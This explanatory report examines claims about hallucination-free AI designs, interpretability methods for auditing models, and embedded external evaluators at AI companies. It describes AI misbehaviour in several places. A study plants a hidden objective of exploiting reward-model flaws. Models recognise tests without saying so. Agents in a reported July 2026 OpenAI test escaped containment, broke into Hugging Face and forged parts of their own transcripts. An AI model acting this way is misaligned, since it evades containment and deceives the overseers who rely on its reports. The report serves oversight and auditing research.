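Aunt[*x*, *z*] = step(Σ Sister[*x*, *y*] × Parent[*y*, *z*])

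The sum runs over every possible *y*, and the step function turns any positive total into 1. If Ann is Bob's sister and Bob is Cal's parent, the product for Bob is 1, so Ann is Cal's aunt.

Tensor logic can also represent people and objects as lists of numbers, so that a program can reason by analogy between similar ones. A setting called temperature controls how freely it does so. Domingos argues that at a temperature of zero, the program makes only strict deductions and does not hallucinate. This guarantee covers the deductions but not the premises. If the data wrongly list Bob as Cal's parent, the program will wrongly conclude that Bob's sister is Cal's aunt. Raising the temperature lets the program draw conclusions that the data do not strictly imply, which is useful but ends the guarantee. Domingos's paper sets out the language and shows how to write existing kinds of model in it, but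 does not report a trained model's score on a test of factuality.

### What a convincing test would need

The companies' evidence mostly comes from tasks with a fixed set of answers or an exact rule for checking them. Testing a claim to have removed hallucination from a general assistant requires open-ended questions, such as requests to explain a court ruling or recommend a treatment, including some that have no answer or contain a false premise. Someone other than the developer should write the questions after the developer has finalised the system. The test should also cover everything between the user's question and the final reply, because the language model can misreport a correct result from a database or solver.

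The evaluators would then have to count right answers, false answers and abstentions separately. These counts can still be misleading if one system answers far more questions than another, as this invented example shows.

| Out of 100 questions | Cautious system | Bold system | Bold system, 40 most confident answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| False answers | 2 | 9 | 1 |
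| False answers as a share of answers | 5% | 10% | 2.5% |

If the bold system also gives only the 40 answers it is most confident about, it makes half as many errors as the cautious one, even though the cautious system at first appears twice as reliable. A new architecture has to beat an ordinary model at equal coverage, which means that both answer the same share of the questions. Otherwise a customer could get the same benefit by raising the ordinary model's confidence threshold.

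The test must also be large. If a system's true error rate is *r* and its errors are independent, its chance of giving *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. A run of 300 correct answers therefore rules out only error rates above 1%, with 95% confidence. To support a claim of fewer than one false answer in 1,000, a system would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row. No finite test could establish that a system *cannot* hallucinate. That would take a proof about the design that covers the truth of the answers as well as their form.

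None of the results described here meets all these conditions. Islam's test of Jev comes from outside the company and shows how accuracy changes when Jev handles fewer messages, but each answer is one of 77 fixed categories. The sudoku demonstration uses a task with fixed rules and a comparison that the company designed. HERB includes open-ended and unanswerable questions, but 2Brains tested its own system on it. The trial of neural diversity compared models of similar size, but the method's authors ran the trial, and the method reduced hallucination by only about a seventh.

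Ordinary language models have come closer. On AA-Omniscience, an outside firm asks them for free-form answers and counts abstentions separately, though it does not compare models at equal coverage. Gemini 4 Argon's rate on that test is 4%, and a new architecture would have to beat a rate like that while answering at least as many questions. Jev could not take the test in its present form, because it can only judge or choose among answers written by something else.

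## Can models be audited, and would smaller or different ones be easier?

A customer who wants to know why a model gave a false answer can face three obstacles. Nobody can yet understand most of what a model computes, even with access to every parameter. The company that owns the model may refuse to share its parameters, training data or internal records. And the model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

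Of the obstacles to auditing a model, only the difficulty of reading its computation could come from its size or design. Access depends on the owner. Anyone can download Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, while 2Brains keeps part of a far smaller system secret. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

### More concepts than neurons

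An engineer can print every number a model stores or computes, but the numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. The model then has to spread each concept over several neurons and use each neuron for several concepts.

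Suppose a tiny model has four neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), and needs to represent six topics. It can give each topic a different pair of neurons.

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax law | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Football | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Medicine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poetry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

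An auditor who sees only that neuron 1 is on can't tell whether the text is in French, about tax law or about chess. Looking at all four neurons gives the answer if the text involves only one concept. But a French poem turns on all four, and so does an article about tax law and medicine, so the auditor can't tell those two apart. This ambiguity is less of a problem in real models, because they have thousands of neurons in each layer and most texts involve few of the concepts they represent.

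With six neurons, the model could give each of the six topics its own neuron. With three, it can assign a pair of neurons to each of three topics, but the other three topics must use one neuron each. If neuron 1 alone means French and neuron 2 alone means poetry, a French poem activates both and can't be distinguished from the topic assigned to that pair. Shrinking a model that still has to represent the same concepts therefore makes its neurons harder to interpret.

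A smaller model may also learn fewer concepts, as in the research Goedecke cites, which would help the auditor. It would be more tangled than a larger model if the number of neurons fell faster than the number of concepts, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Undoing the tangle with a dictionary

The sparse autoencoders that researchers used to find features for familiar names are meant to undo superposition by using dictionaries that can have far more entries than the model has neurons. In the example above, the ideal dictionary would have six entries, and the entry for French would be (1, 1, 0, 0).

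A dictionary can rebuild the numbers well and still have the wrong entries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four designs on artificial data, for which they knew the true features. A common measure of how well an autoencoder rebuilds its input is:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared rebuilding error ÷ variance of the original numbers)

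Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so an auditor can't tell from a good reconstruction score whether the dictionary has also missed most of them.

Autoencoders have also done poorly on a practical task. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the detector's training data. A simple probe on the hidden states beat the autoencoders and took little compute to run. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find, and an auditor may not know in advance what is wrong with a model. Autoencoders could still be useful for finding such unknown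 problems.

### Following one answer through the model

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. They copy part of the model into a form that people can read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a substitute for the neurons in every layer and leave the attention heads unchanged. The substitute consists of features, each of which takes input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.

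For a given prompt, software then calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

If a feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to a second feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to the second feature's input. These contributions form a graph of influences from the prompt to the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku used the state as an intermediate step. The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the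 two-step one.

The method often gives much less than this. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight, by their own judgement, for about a quarter of prompts, and they add that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the problem is that the substitute is not an exact copy. For a small 18-layer model, the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. To study a single prompt, they add an "error node" wherever the substitute differs from the original. For example, if the features supply 6 units of a total of 10, the error node supplies the other 4, but nobody can say what those 4 units represent.

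Circuit tracing also takes the attention heads' behaviour as given. It can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the word the information came from. If the model attended to the wrong paragraph when writing a lawyer's summary, the reason could be what the auditor wanted to know.

Size is another obstacle, since the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Software can cut the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Someone then has to label and group the remaining nodes.

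Finding nothing in a graph doesn't clear a model either. In about half of the rhyming poems Lindsey and colleagues examined, they found features for the rhyme word active before Haiku began the second line, so it had apparently planned the rhyme. In the others, Haiku may have improvised, or the tool may have missed a plan. An auditor who found no hidden purpose would face the same uncertainty.

An explanation of how a model handles one prompt may not apply to the next. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced how three models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Even for this simple task, the models used different circuits depending on how the prompt was built. But the circuits fell into a few groups, so an auditor might be able to study one example from each.

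### Training a model to be readable

All these methods try to interpret a model already trained for other purposes. If opacity is avoidable, it should be possible to train a model that is easier to interpret from the start, and OpenAI has done this on a small scale.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code with most of their weights, the parameters that connect one part of a model to another, set to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

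The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its prediction error within a set limit. What remained was the circuit for that task. Circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

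The researchers could completely describe the quotation-mark circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records whether it is single or double. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type.

Reading a second circuit exposed a fault that the researchers might not have thought to test for, which shows why such detail could matter to an auditor. The model calculates how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers saw that a long list would dilute the average and predicted that the model would then close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

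Shrinking a model by removing parts after training does not make the remaining parts easier to read. The researchers also removed everything the task didn't need from the ordinary models, and the circuits that remained were still 16 times larger than those in the sparse models.

When Gao and colleagues made a model larger by widening it, but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret, because each neuron had fewer connections. They suggest that an ordinary model may be a compressed approximation of a much larger, untangled one, in which case the larger model would be the easier one to interpret.

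A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. The ordinary models included Pythia-70m, whose weights were not readable even though it has only about 70 million parameters and is roughly 40,000 times smaller than Kimi K3.

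Sparse models are easier to check, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total size, the more weights the researchers forced to zero, the worse the model predicted code. Sparse training therefore doesn't provide the cheap, easy-to-check design that Cringely hopes for.

Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They picked three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each by hand still took a researcher about a day. They think building a frontier model this way is infeasible, but they hope to match the ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

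A possible compromise is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers. When researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change in another task had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest building sparse companions for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, to avoid decoding the whole model.

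### Models built around named concepts

The startup Guide Labs takes a less drastic approach. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company says it can trace every token the model writes to the prompt, to concepts that people understand and to the training data. It also says the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data, and that users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

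If that holds up, readable design requires giving up far less than OpenAI's experiment suggests. But it is unclear what the concepts explain. A critic in an online discussion of *Steerling-8B* describes it as an ordinary kind of network whose final hidden states pass through a sparse autoencoder just before the model produces its output. The developers apparently also trained the autoencoder's features to match labelled concepts. The critic warns that the model could then look interpretable even if those concepts did not cause its outputs.

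Even if the concepts control the output, they would explain only the last step. Suppose the model refuses a loan and the active concept is "credit risk". The earlier layers activated that concept for this applicant, and they may be as hard to interpret as those in any other model. The software package that Guide Labs released also lists a small correction term beside the concepts, and an auditor would want to know how much the output depends on it.

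Besides the named concepts, Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands that nobody had trained the model to learn, including one for British spelling and one for broken text encoding. The company presents this as a strength because the concepts were easy to find, but someone still has to search for them and label them.

Other designs can make auditing harder. Jev writes no reasoning, so an auditor can examine only its probabilities, although its fixed options make it easy to test on labelled cases. The 2Brains design keeps facts in a separate store, which would let an auditor see which records the system used for an answer, but an ordinary retrieval system can log the same information.

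### What works on the largest models

Interpretability researchers have become more modest about reading whole models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other organisations, concluded that the methods needed both conceptual and practical improvements, and that researchers still had to work out how best to apply them to particular goals.

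In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. The team wrote that progress on reverse-engineering had been disappointing, and that most existing techniques struggled with large models, long chains of reasoning and agents in complex environments.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team previously aimed mainly to understand fully how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has turned to research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and catching it as it happens.

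Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it more easily than they can interpret a model's internal activity. This written reasoning may be becoming less useful to auditors. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. More capable models could therefore become harder to audit this way, which would make tools that read internal activity more urgent.

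The tool that has made the most progress on a large model describes individual hidden states rather than explaining the whole computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One receives a hidden state and describes it in words, and the other is trained to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Both receive a higher reward the closer the rebuilt state is to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original state.

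Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It helped to diagnose several behaviours and revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the tool's training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly require the descriptions to be true or clear. A description could read well and be partly wrong, like any other text from a language model, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

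Across these approaches, the most complete explanations come from the smallest models.

| Approach | Scale reached | What an auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Complete circuits for a few simple coding tasks |
| Steerling | 8 billion parameters | Named concepts behind each token, with their causal role in dispute |
| Circuit tracing | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Partial explanations for about a quarter of prompts |
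| Natural language autoencoders | Claude Opus 4.6 | Descriptions in words that need separate checks |

Opacity is therefore avoidable in small models doing simple tasks, but this is unproven for anything like a current chatbot. The evidence doesn't support the idea that a smaller model of ordinary design would be transparent.

### Finding a planted objective

An audit can succeed by finding the fault that matters, without explaining everything a model computes. Anthropic tested whether auditors could do this with an ordinary language model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The teams did not know the aim or how the researchers had instilled it.

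The model's underlying aim was to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on documents describing supposed flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model began to add chocolate to dishes where it did not belong, and it also exploited flaws that it had encountered only in the documents.

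Three of the four teams discovered this. They had access to the model's parameters and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to get revealing answers from the model, and searches of the training text. The team that failed could only send the model prompts.

Only one team failed, so the experiment can't show exactly how much the extra access helped. The training data also contained documents that practically explained the fault, and a fault that arose by accident might not come with such documents. Still, the other teams succeeded without a complete account of the model's computation, so auditors don't have to wait for one.

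Later work depends less on training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the training data. They still needed access to the model's internal activity, which ordinary customers of Anthropic or OpenAI cannot see.

### Evaluators inside the companies

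Much can go wrong before anyone tries to read a model. According to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026 escaped the isolated systems meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's current system for monitoring written reasoning was not running at the time, but the company later wrote that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

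Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had successfully faked small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out having missed better forgeries. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no sign in either organisation's report that anyone had examined the model's internal activity. A model designed to be easier to read would have made little difference under those conditions.

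The model in that incident was a research model, not a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release, so they could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier. Apollo argues that evaluators need the same access as employees.

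Reviewers also relied heavily on what companies chose to send them. METR's evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, included five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

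In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines the terms in that announcement with those the assessors published.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
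| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Can sample the model at different stages and see transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and other misconduct | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from other safety researchers. Mowshowitz adds that Goodfire's role, the one devoted to reading the models' internals, looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent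 check than a report addressed to outsiders would.

The publishing terms limit what readers can verify. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits in public as essential. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and say how it weakens the conclusions.
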